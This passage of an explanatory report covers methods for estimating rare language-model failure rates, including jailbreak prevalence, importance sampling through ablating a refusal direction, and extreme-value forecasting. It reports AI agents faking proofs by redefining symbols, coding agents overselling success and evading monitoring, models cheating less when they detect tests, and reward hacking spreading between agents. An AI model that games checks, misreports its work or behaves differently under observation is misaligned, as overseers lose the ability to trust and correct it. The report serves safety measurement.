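- **Bound its share.** If a search of 1.3 million conversations finds no such attack, its share is probably below 3 in 1.3 million. At a 20% success rate, that means fewer than 0.05 failures per 100,000 turns. The bound holds only if the search would have recognised the attack and people do not take it up later.
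- **Report it separately as a conditional rate.** For example, each attempt per million turns would add 0.2 failures per million.

The last option is the safest for a jailbreak that works on most questions, because once someone publishes the jailbreak, its use could jump from zero to thousands of attempts a day.

### How common attacks are

Published figures for the share of attack traffic differ by a factor of about a hundred, largely because they measure different things. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classified about 110,000 of 2.2 million public conversations (5%) as jailbreak attempts. At that share, the conversion above would give about 1,000 failures per 100,000 turns.

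But the 5% mostly measures offensive language. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if software scored the user's text above 0.5 for toxicity, whatever the user intended. A request to translate an insult could therefore count as an attempt, while a polite request for help making a nerve agent might not. The data also include about 78,000 conversations from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and others from a website that encouraged people to share their wildest chats.

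The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Anthropic's real traffic give a much lower figure. In December 2025, their final system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure covers only weapons-related requests, and it isn't a count of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues treat a low rate as a sign that the system rarely refuses harmless requests, which implies that many of the flags are false alarms. An earlier version flagged 0.38%, but the drop doesn't mean attacks became rarer, because the classifiers had changed.

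Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their correction works here too:

> attack share = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier detects 90% of attacks and flags 0.05% of traffic. If it wrongly flags 0.04% of harmless queries, about one query in 9,000 is an attack, but if it wrongly flags 0.049%, only about one in 90,000 is. A developer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a few queries per 100,000 to get a usable answer, and that rate may differ between languages and subjects.

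Reading a sample of flagged conversations is more reliable. If 20% of them are real attacks, detected attacks make up 0.01% of traffic. To estimate how many attacks the classifier missed, the developer also has to read unflagged conversations. Finding no attacks in 10,000 of them would still leave an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of missed attacks, three times the share already detected. In Anthropic's system, a first check that uses little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate classifier. Missed attacks are probably concentrated in that 5.5%, so a developer could take most of the sample from it and a smaller part from the remaining traffic.

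Enforcement statistics are less useful. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The nearly eightfold rise could come from more misuse, more users or better detection. The totals can also include accounts banned for using Claude from an unsupported region or for breaking the terms of service. Anthropic does not give the number of active accounts alongside the totals, and an account that made one attack counts the same as one that made a thousand.

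Some traffic may have no recorded flags to count. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors generated the 133 million exchanges through the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flags. An analyst who assumed that no flags meant no attacks would underestimate the share of attacks in this traffic.

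Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Until one exists, outsiders have to guess the attack share, which affects the result more than any other number in the calculation. They can at least publish the incident rate for several attack shares, as in the table above, so that a developer with access to the logs can pick the right row.

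### What a clean result proves

A red team or benchmark often finds no failures in a stratum. Kaur measures how much such a result should change anyone's mind with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. For 520 clean prompts, the size of AdvBench, and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is

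> [(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44%. Kaur's choice of two similar rates only partly explains why the ratio is close to 1, since the ratio would still be 0.59 if the alternative were a model that never fails.

The same 520 prompts are strong evidence about more common failures:

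| Failure rates compared | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

How low the ratio must be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a risky model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates were equally likely beforehand, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 0.01. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, reaching that ratio takes 9,204 clean prompts.

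These numbers depend on the prompts being independent trials, which is doubtful because benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur's approximate correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as 274 independent prompts, and the likelihood ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.87. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. With the same inputs, it gives a ratio of 0.83. If all ten prompts from a template always had the same result, the ratio would be 0.97. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

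Repeated responses to one prompt are also not independent. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, and Kaur points out that the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The number of harmful responses was therefore between 4 and 20 out of 1,640, or 0.2% to 1.2%, and the report does not give enough information to narrow this range. Broadwater's 9,000 responses per model likewise come from only 90 prompts. These responses measure the failure rate on those prompts precisely, but five prompts per category are a small sample of what users might ask.

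Kaur argues that a whole human red-teaming campaign should count as one trial, even if the expert tries 100 variations, because each variation is based on the response to the last. A single campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts if it reliably distinguishes risky models from acceptable ones. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio for risky versus acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

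If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and a failed campaign is only weak evidence that the model is acceptable. The attack success rate on risky models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone does not show how strong the evidence from a clean result is. Kaur recommends measuring this rate on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and notes that developers routinely build such models but almost none report the rate. The success rate on acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone must first establish by other means that a model is acceptable.

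## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

A test that finds no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, even if it covers 700,000 conversations. Testers can often learn more from the same queries by measuring how close the model came to failing on each one. To do this, they need to distinguish failures that are rare because users seldom send the query that causes them from those that are rare because the model seldom gives the bad response to a common query.

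### Rare queries and rare responses

The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that the model fails on it when a tester samples one response at random. The overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability over the queries that users send. These three invented models all fail once in 100,000 queries on average:

| Queries that can cause the failure | Their elicitation probability | Chance of seeing a failure: 100,000 queries, one response each | Chance of seeing a failure: 1,000 queries, 100 responses each |
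|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | 47% |
| All | 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 63% |

Both tests use 100,000 responses. Sampling many responses to each query works well for the third model but is nearly useless for the first, because 1,000 queries will probably not include the one that causes it to fail.

Models often have a small chance of responding harmfully to requests they usually handle safely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the likeliest next word, but gave at least one to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 random responses per request. Some of these may be the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one safe response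 in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed.

### Importance sampling over model outputs

To measure how often a model gives a rare response, a tester can sample from an altered copy that gives it often, then weight the results to recover the original model's rate. Angell and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They compare the model's internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of this direction while the model runs makes it refuse less often.
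2. They sample responses from the altered model, and a grader marks the harmful ones.
3. They weight each harmful response by *p(x)/q(x)*, as in any importance sampling. Here *p(x)* is the probability that the original model would write exactly that text, and *q(x)* is the probability that the altered model would.

Suppose the original model complies with a request once in 10,000 times and the altered one complies half the time. In 500 responses, the altered model would comply about 250 times, while the original would have about a 95% chance of never complying.

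As in simulated traffic, the weights can vary enormously because they multiply, here over tokens, the words or word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If the original model is 5% less likely than the altered one to choose each of 200 tokens, the response's weight is about 0.00004, and if it is 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000.

Angell and colleagues limit this variation in two ways. They can let the altered model write only the start of a response and the original model finish it, so that only the start affects the weight. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. If half of the mixture comes from the original model, no token can have a weight above 2, although the product over ten tokens can still reach about 1,000. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings with the cross-entropy method, which driverless-car researchers also used.

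Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. However, the plain-sampling figures came from 10,000 responses per request, which is too few to check the rarest estimates. A request with a true elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 responses. If it does, the plain-sampling estimate will be at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high. The comparison excluded requests that produced no failures in the plain sample. Angell and colleagues also report much lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which no plain sample of this size could confirm.

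The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues then had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The rewordings often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about 1 in 8 million in the original wording to 28% in the worst rewording. In plain sampling with 100 responses per request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 11% of requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording.

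If users chose evenly among the 26 wordings of that first request, its average elicitation probability would be at least 1%, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A very precise estimate for one wording therefore does little to help estimate an incident rate. With a fixed budget, a tester would usually do better to test more wordings, with fewer responses to each, and those wordings should be as common in the test as they are in real use.

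### Earlier work on rare inputs

This research began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which tested methods for estimating how often a random prompt would make a small model choose a particular next token. The model always chose the most likely token, so a token was rare only because the prompts that led to it were rare. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method was limited to the computation of about 65,000 runs of the model.

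Importance sampling over prompts gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, but it works only if the search finds prompts that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that scrambles its input into a code using a cryptographic hash. Nobody could find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

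A retest showed that this problem matters in practice. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which a tester could not do for a real system. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the estimates without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the best earlier activation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own activation method was less biased, but the earlier one scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Overestimating may be the safer mistake when a failure could cause a catastrophe.

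### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling over outputs can't reveal a dangerous query that is missing from the test set. Extreme-value forecasting tries to predict how dangerous the missing queries are from the pattern among the riskiest queries tested. Researchers at Anthropic proposed the method in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. They estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and convert it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

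> log(share of queries that score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

To forecast the highest score among *n* queries, they extend the line to a share of 1/*n*. A straight line on this scale means that whenever the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability is multiplied by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

| How rare the query is | log₁₀ of its elicitation probability | Elicitation probability | Source |
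|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −6 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | −2.5 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A tester turns the line into an incident rate by adding up the elicitation probabilities of all the queries. If the pattern holds throughout, a million queries would produce about 0.025 failures on average, or one per 40 million queries. The ten riskiest queries would account for about 40% of this and the 1,000 riskiest for about 95%. A test set of 1,000 queries contains only about one of those 1,000 riskiest, so averaging the test set's elicitation probabilities would typically give a rate about 15 times too low.

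The Anthropic researchers tested the method with queries about 19 dangerous substances, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 500,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The average errors, converted to factors, were:

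| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 300 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must have raised the average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

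In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling responses. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this probability is lower than the chance of a harmful response. In a smaller test, they sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, probably in part because these elicitation probabilities were much higher. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities that the forecast needs.

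### Why the queries must come from the deployment distribution

The forecast depends on how rare each query is in real use. Suppose attacks are 100 times as common in the test set as in real traffic, and they have all the highest scores. A score that only 1 in 1,000 test queries reaches is then reached by only 1 in 100,000 real queries. To forecast the riskiest of a million real queries, the tester should therefore extend the line only to 1 in 10,000 of the test distribution. This lowers the forecast in the example above from 1 in 340 to 1 in 32,000. A test set with too few attacks makes the forecast too low. A tester who knows what share of real traffic each kind of query makes up can correct either error by weighting the queries before ranking them.

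The Anthropic researchers assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and drew both from the same pool. Their results therefore support forecasts of failures over more queries of the same kind, but not after a change in what users ask.

The forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real user prompts from WildChat marked as toxic, and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

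Schwarzer and Niekum identify three sources of error. The first is chance variation in the highest few scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The second is a tail that curves instead of following a straight line. The third is a rare kind of query missing from the test set. If one query in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 would include about ten.

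They propose fine-tuning the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training used large sets of tasks, so it probably helps only with the kinds of task in those sets.

### What the newer methods save

Several groups reported more efficient methods in 2026. In the post "Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts" (a rollout is one sampled response), Pernice and Aranguri start from an altered model that rarely refuses, as Angell and colleagues do. They blend the altered and original models in different proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a request. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rises, so they extend the line to the original model alone to estimate its compliance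 rate.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (ICML, 2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues repeatedly cut a response at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest. They accept or reject each change by a rule that favours extreme responses, then correct the estimate for this bias. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. They pause many half-written responses at intervals, copy the ones that seem likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. Each copy gets a share of the original response's weight, so the estimate is right on average even if they choose badly which responses to copy or drop.

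| Method | Tested on | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 313 harmful requests, five models | Plain sampling | 10 to 20 times fewer responses |
| Pernice and Aranguri | 200 harmful requests, one model | Plain sampling and importance sampling | Up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling |
| Dorman and colleagues | Mainly one story opening, one very small model | Plain sampling with as many tokens | Estimates for responses orders of magnitude rarer |
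| Liu and colleagues | Story openings and harmful requests, three models | Plain sampling and two other methods | About 2 times fewer responses than plain sampling in the main test |

The reported reductions in the number of responses needed are not comparable, because the studies measured different things. Pernice and Aranguri took requests on which the model had not failed in 100 responses, and tested how well each method could pick out those on which it failed at least once in 100,000. This test measures how well a method sorts requests, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score. Their post therefore does not show that 30 times fewer responses give an equally accurate failure rate. Nor does it show that their method beats the one used by Angell and colleagues, because the post's importance sampling drew every response entirely from the altered model,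 without the mixing or switching that Angell and colleagues used.

The extrapolation is also long. With 100 responses per blend, Pernice and Aranguri can measure compliance rates down to about 1%, so they have to extend the line by three orders of magnitude to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that savings depend heavily on the task. They estimated how often a small story-writing model produced a toxic story, which happened about 1.2 times in 100,000. With 14,336 responses per run, their best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000 between runs, larger than the rate itself. The standard deviation for plain sampling would have been about 2.9 in 100,000, so it would need about twice as many responses to be as precise. Angell and colleagues' method was less precise than plain sampling in this test, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in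 100,000. Its advantage may depend on having an altered model that suits the failure.

Dorman and colleagues measured how hard the stories were to read, not how harmful they were. Their method needs a graded measure to guide the search towards a failure, so it would struggle with a failure that gives no partial signs. The highest-scoring stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the readability formula treats as very long words. In a safety test, the search could similarly find responses that the grader wrongly scores as failures instead of real ones.

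Two other methods search for rare queries by splitting one small probability into larger ones. If each of five increasingly severe thresholds is exceeded by 10% of the cases that passed the one before, the final probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating a probability this small takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for plain sampling at 10% error. It applied the idea to jailbreaks in a simulated population of users, with the share of attackers as an input. The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error may be much larger.

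In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model writes extremely long or repetitive responses. They need only to send prompts and read the responses, and as few as 200 tests can be enough. But their prompts are artificial sequences of tokens, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. To get an incident rate from a method like this, a tester would have to replace the artificial prompts with a model of what users send.

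### Errors that give no warning

All of these methods can give a precise-looking estimate that is badly wrong. In importance sampling, the altered model may almost never produce some of the original model's failures. For example, the altered model may usually comply from the first sentence, while the original sometimes refuses and then helps anyway. To check for this, a tester can collect failures from another source, such as plain sampling or another altered model, and calculate how likely the original model and the altered model used for the estimate were to write each one. If the original was far more likely to write them, the estimate probably leaves out failures of that kind.

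The same problem arises if someone widens the definition of failure after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the grader's threshold and reused the old responses. Angell and colleagues' method then gave a rate 58% too low, because it had concentrated on failures under the old definition. Liu and colleagues' method stayed within 15% of the correct rate. Testers who use an altered model should therefore settle the definition before sampling, or sample again whenever the definition changes.

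A few very large weights can also dominate the estimate, which then has a small effective sample size. Testers should read the flagged responses with the largest weights, because a single grading mistake can dominate the estimate in the same way. If the altered model refuses half the time and the original nearly always does, each refusal has a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one refusal as a failure in a sample of 500 responses then adds about 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

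A large effective sample size doesn't show that an estimate is reliable, because the sample may not yet include a response with a huge weight. In Liu and colleagues' test, the version with the largest effective sample size gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Repeating the estimate several times is a better check. If most runs give a low rate and a few give a much higher one, the low runs probably didn't sample such a response.

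Methods that change a response step by step need a further check, because they can get stuck among similar responses. Dorman and colleagues compare separate chains of changes and discard results where the chains disagree. They also compare the estimates from half of each chain with those from the whole chain. Some estimates for the rarest failures changed by nearly 100%, so they trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

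Extreme-value forecasts can be wrong if the tail changes shape beyond the data. A tester can check them by hiding most of the test queries, forecasting the highest score among the hidden ones from the rest, and repeating this with many random splits. The tester can also fit the line to the top 10 scores and again to the top 50, since a large difference between the two forecasts suggests a curved tail. For Pernice and Aranguri's method, a tester can similarly leave out the blends closest to the original model and see whether the line predicts them.

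These checks can't reveal a kind of query that is missing from all the data, but red-team results sometimes can. Suppose a red-teamer finds a query that fails half the time, while the line in the example above predicts a failure probability of only 1 in 340 for the riskiest query in a million. If even one in a million user queries is of this kind, these queries alone would cause 0.5 failures per million queries, 20 times the total that the line predicts. The tester should then estimate these queries' contribution to the overall failure rate separately and add it to the forecast.

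## When users, attackers or the model itself change the rate

Multiplying a frequency by a failure probability gives a good forecast only if both stay roughly the same after release. They mostly do in aviation, because pilots don't search for the encounter that TCAS handles worst, and TCAS runs the same logic in a simulator as in flight. But some users of language models look for flaws and share what they find, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The method can still work for language models, but only if testers stop treating some of its inputs as constants.

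### Attackers copy what works

Attackers who fail try something else, and those who succeed repeat the method and may publish it, so attempts shift towards methods that work. Suppose attackers use ten methods equally often, of which nine succeed 1% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time. If everyone switches to the best method, the average success rate rises from 5.9% to 50%. The model then fails more than eight times as often, although neither the model nor the number of attacks has changed.

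The number of attacks can also grow, so estimates from old logs can be too low. Suppose the use of a method doubles every week, and an analyst estimates its frequency from the last 12 weeks of conversations. That average is about a sixth of the latest week's frequency, and four weeks later it is about a hundredth of the current frequency. Accidental hazards don't grow in this way. The SA01 fault in TCAS, for example, did not become more common once engineers knew about it.

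In one documented case, a method for cheating an automatic checker spread among AI agents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem, and the checker accepted the result. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The method's frequency was zero before the discovery, so nobody could have predicted from earlier logs how common it would become.

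As with jailbreaks that are missing from the logs, an analyst can give a conditional estimate alongside the usual one. Suppose one turn in a million uses a certain jailbreak, which works half the time. At that frequency, it causes 0.05 failures per 100,000 turns. If the jailbreak spreads to one turn in 10,000, it causes 5 per 100,000. Both numbers are more useful than their weighted average to someone deciding whether to fix the flaw before release. If the analyst thinks the jailbreak has a 10% chance of spreading this far, that average is about 0.55 per 100,000, which is far from the rate in either case.

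The conditional estimate also shows the value of a quick response. At a billion turns a day, a jailbreak that is used in one turn in 10,000 and works half the time would cause 50,000 failures a day. Blocking it after one day instead of ten would reduce the total from 500,000 failures to 50,000, the same reduction as cutting its success rate from 50% to 5% over the ten days.

### New abilities bring new uses

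Ordinary drift, such as the fall in coursework during school holidays, changes how common existing uses are. An analyst can update the weight given to each use and keep the failure probabilities already measured. But a more capable model or a new tool can create uses that don't appear in the logs and have no measured failure probability. If a model that could only draft emails gains the ability to send them, some users will let it manage their inboxes. Replaying old conversations can't show how often it will send a message to the wrong person.

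People may also give a more capable model longer tasks. If a model fails once in 100,000 turns, about one 10-turn task in 10,000 will contain a failure. If the next model fails half as often per turn but people use it for 500-turn tasks, about one task in 400 will contain a failure, which is 25 times the earlier rate.

After the failures that led it to pause a long-running model, OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match both the distribution and the length of real runs. It also began to judge the overall aim of a sequence of actions, not just whether each action was allowed. A grader that reads one action at a time can miss a failure that builds up over hundreds of acceptable steps.

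Failure rates measured in a limited release to employees may not hold for the public. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. One was overselling success, such as reporting unfinished work as complete. The other was evading monitoring, such as adding code to a project's main version without the required approval. These are the shares of sessions with severe cases:

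| Source of sessions | Overselling success | Evading monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The users, tasks and models may all differ between the two sources, so the figures can't show which difference matters most. But if Transluce had used its own sessions to predict the rates in SWE-chat, its forecast for overselling would have been about 18 times too low.

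An analyst can include a new use in the calculation as a separate stratum with a range of possible shares of turns. If the model fails in 1 in 1,000 of these turns, the new use adds 2 failures per 100,000 turns when it makes up 2% of all turns, and 10 when it makes up 10%. The developer can also decide in advance when the forecast expires, for example when more than 2% of turns use a new tool, and make a new estimate from the latest traffic at that point.

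### How easily models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had another copy of the model read each conversation and classify it as real use or a test. A monitor checked the original model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would scheme or cheat). Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

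| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasons about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

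Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real ones. On all three measures, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates, so the detector labelled at most about 14% of them as tests. If GPT-5.2 never failed in conversations that the detector would label as tests, and its failures were spread evenly over the rest, replay would underestimate the failure rate by at most about 9%. That error is small compared with the others in the replay forecasts. Under the same assumption, conventional tests would reveal almost no failures.

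The error could be larger for failures that happen mainly in conversations that look like tests, such as requests for help with weapons. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 replay its own conversations, so their experiment could not show whether a new model would notice that the earlier responses in a conversation are not in its own style.

### Why agents did worse in tests than in real use

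In November 2026, OpenAI researchers found that all six models they studied succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond, and they compared the evaluations with real decisions that tested a comparable distinction. People usually worry about the opposite difference, in which a model behaves better when it recognises a test and the measured failure rate is therefore too low.

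This may be because the models misunderstood the purpose of the test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent might work around a restriction because it believes it is being tested on how persistently it pursues a goal, when the test is actually of whether it respects restrictions.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the purpose of the evaluation changed success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This fits a pattern OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards.

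The experiment shows that beliefs about a test's purpose can change the result, but it doesn't show that they cause the whole gap. The real decisions may also have been easier than the ones in the evaluations, since it is hard to match real situations to test situations.

A smaller experiment found the more familiar effect, in which a model cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test that gives the model a tempting chance to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.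 Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task whose grading had exploitable flaws, so a low rate in honeypots may not carry over to other work.

The two studies may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment announces a test and reveals that it measures behaviour. That is close to stating the test's correct purpose, which also had a large effect in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

Correcting a failure rate requires knowing how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often the model recognises tests. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

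Testers can measure the effect by running the same scenarios with different statements about the test's purpose. If the failure rate changes fivefold, as it did for Fable 5.2, they shouldn't use either result as the failure probability in real use without other evidence. They can also compare an older model's failure rates in tests and in deployment. If the older model failed in 10% of tests and 4% of comparable real situations, multiplying the new model's test failure rate by 0.4 gives a rough correction. This assumes that the new model reacts to tests as the old one did, but the two versions of Fable reacted differently.

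Some models may also behave differently when they believe nobody is monitoring them. OpenAI warns that greater awareness of their situation could help future models get around oversight when the company uses them internally. Testers can add visible monitoring as a variable in the deployment-distribution model and estimate separate failure rates with and without it.

### Failures that spread between agents

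An average failure rate can be correct and still not show the danger of many failures happening at once. Copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make others fail. If a popular website adds text that misleads agents, thousands of them could make the same mistake within an hour. Aircraft with TCAS also share software, but an encounter that triggers a fault usually involves only two aircraft.

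Agents can also copy failures from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass. Vaid told the agents not to write code specifically to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

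Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) also cheated. Even when a cheat is rejected, other agents can still see code that passes the faulty test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

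Copying does not explain all of this. About 21 of the 191 other agents (11%) cheated in that first round, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of them must have had another reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none who saw an empty record. A shared instruction had an even larger effect. When agents working alone read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who saw neither this sentence nor any earlier work.

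Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to tell whether agents fail together because they copy each other or because they share a cause. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a group of OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. Bad behaviour seems to have spread through the board, but agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Both explanations affect an incident rate in the same way, by making failures cluster, but they call for different remedies because cutting communication between agents does not remove a flaw that they all share.

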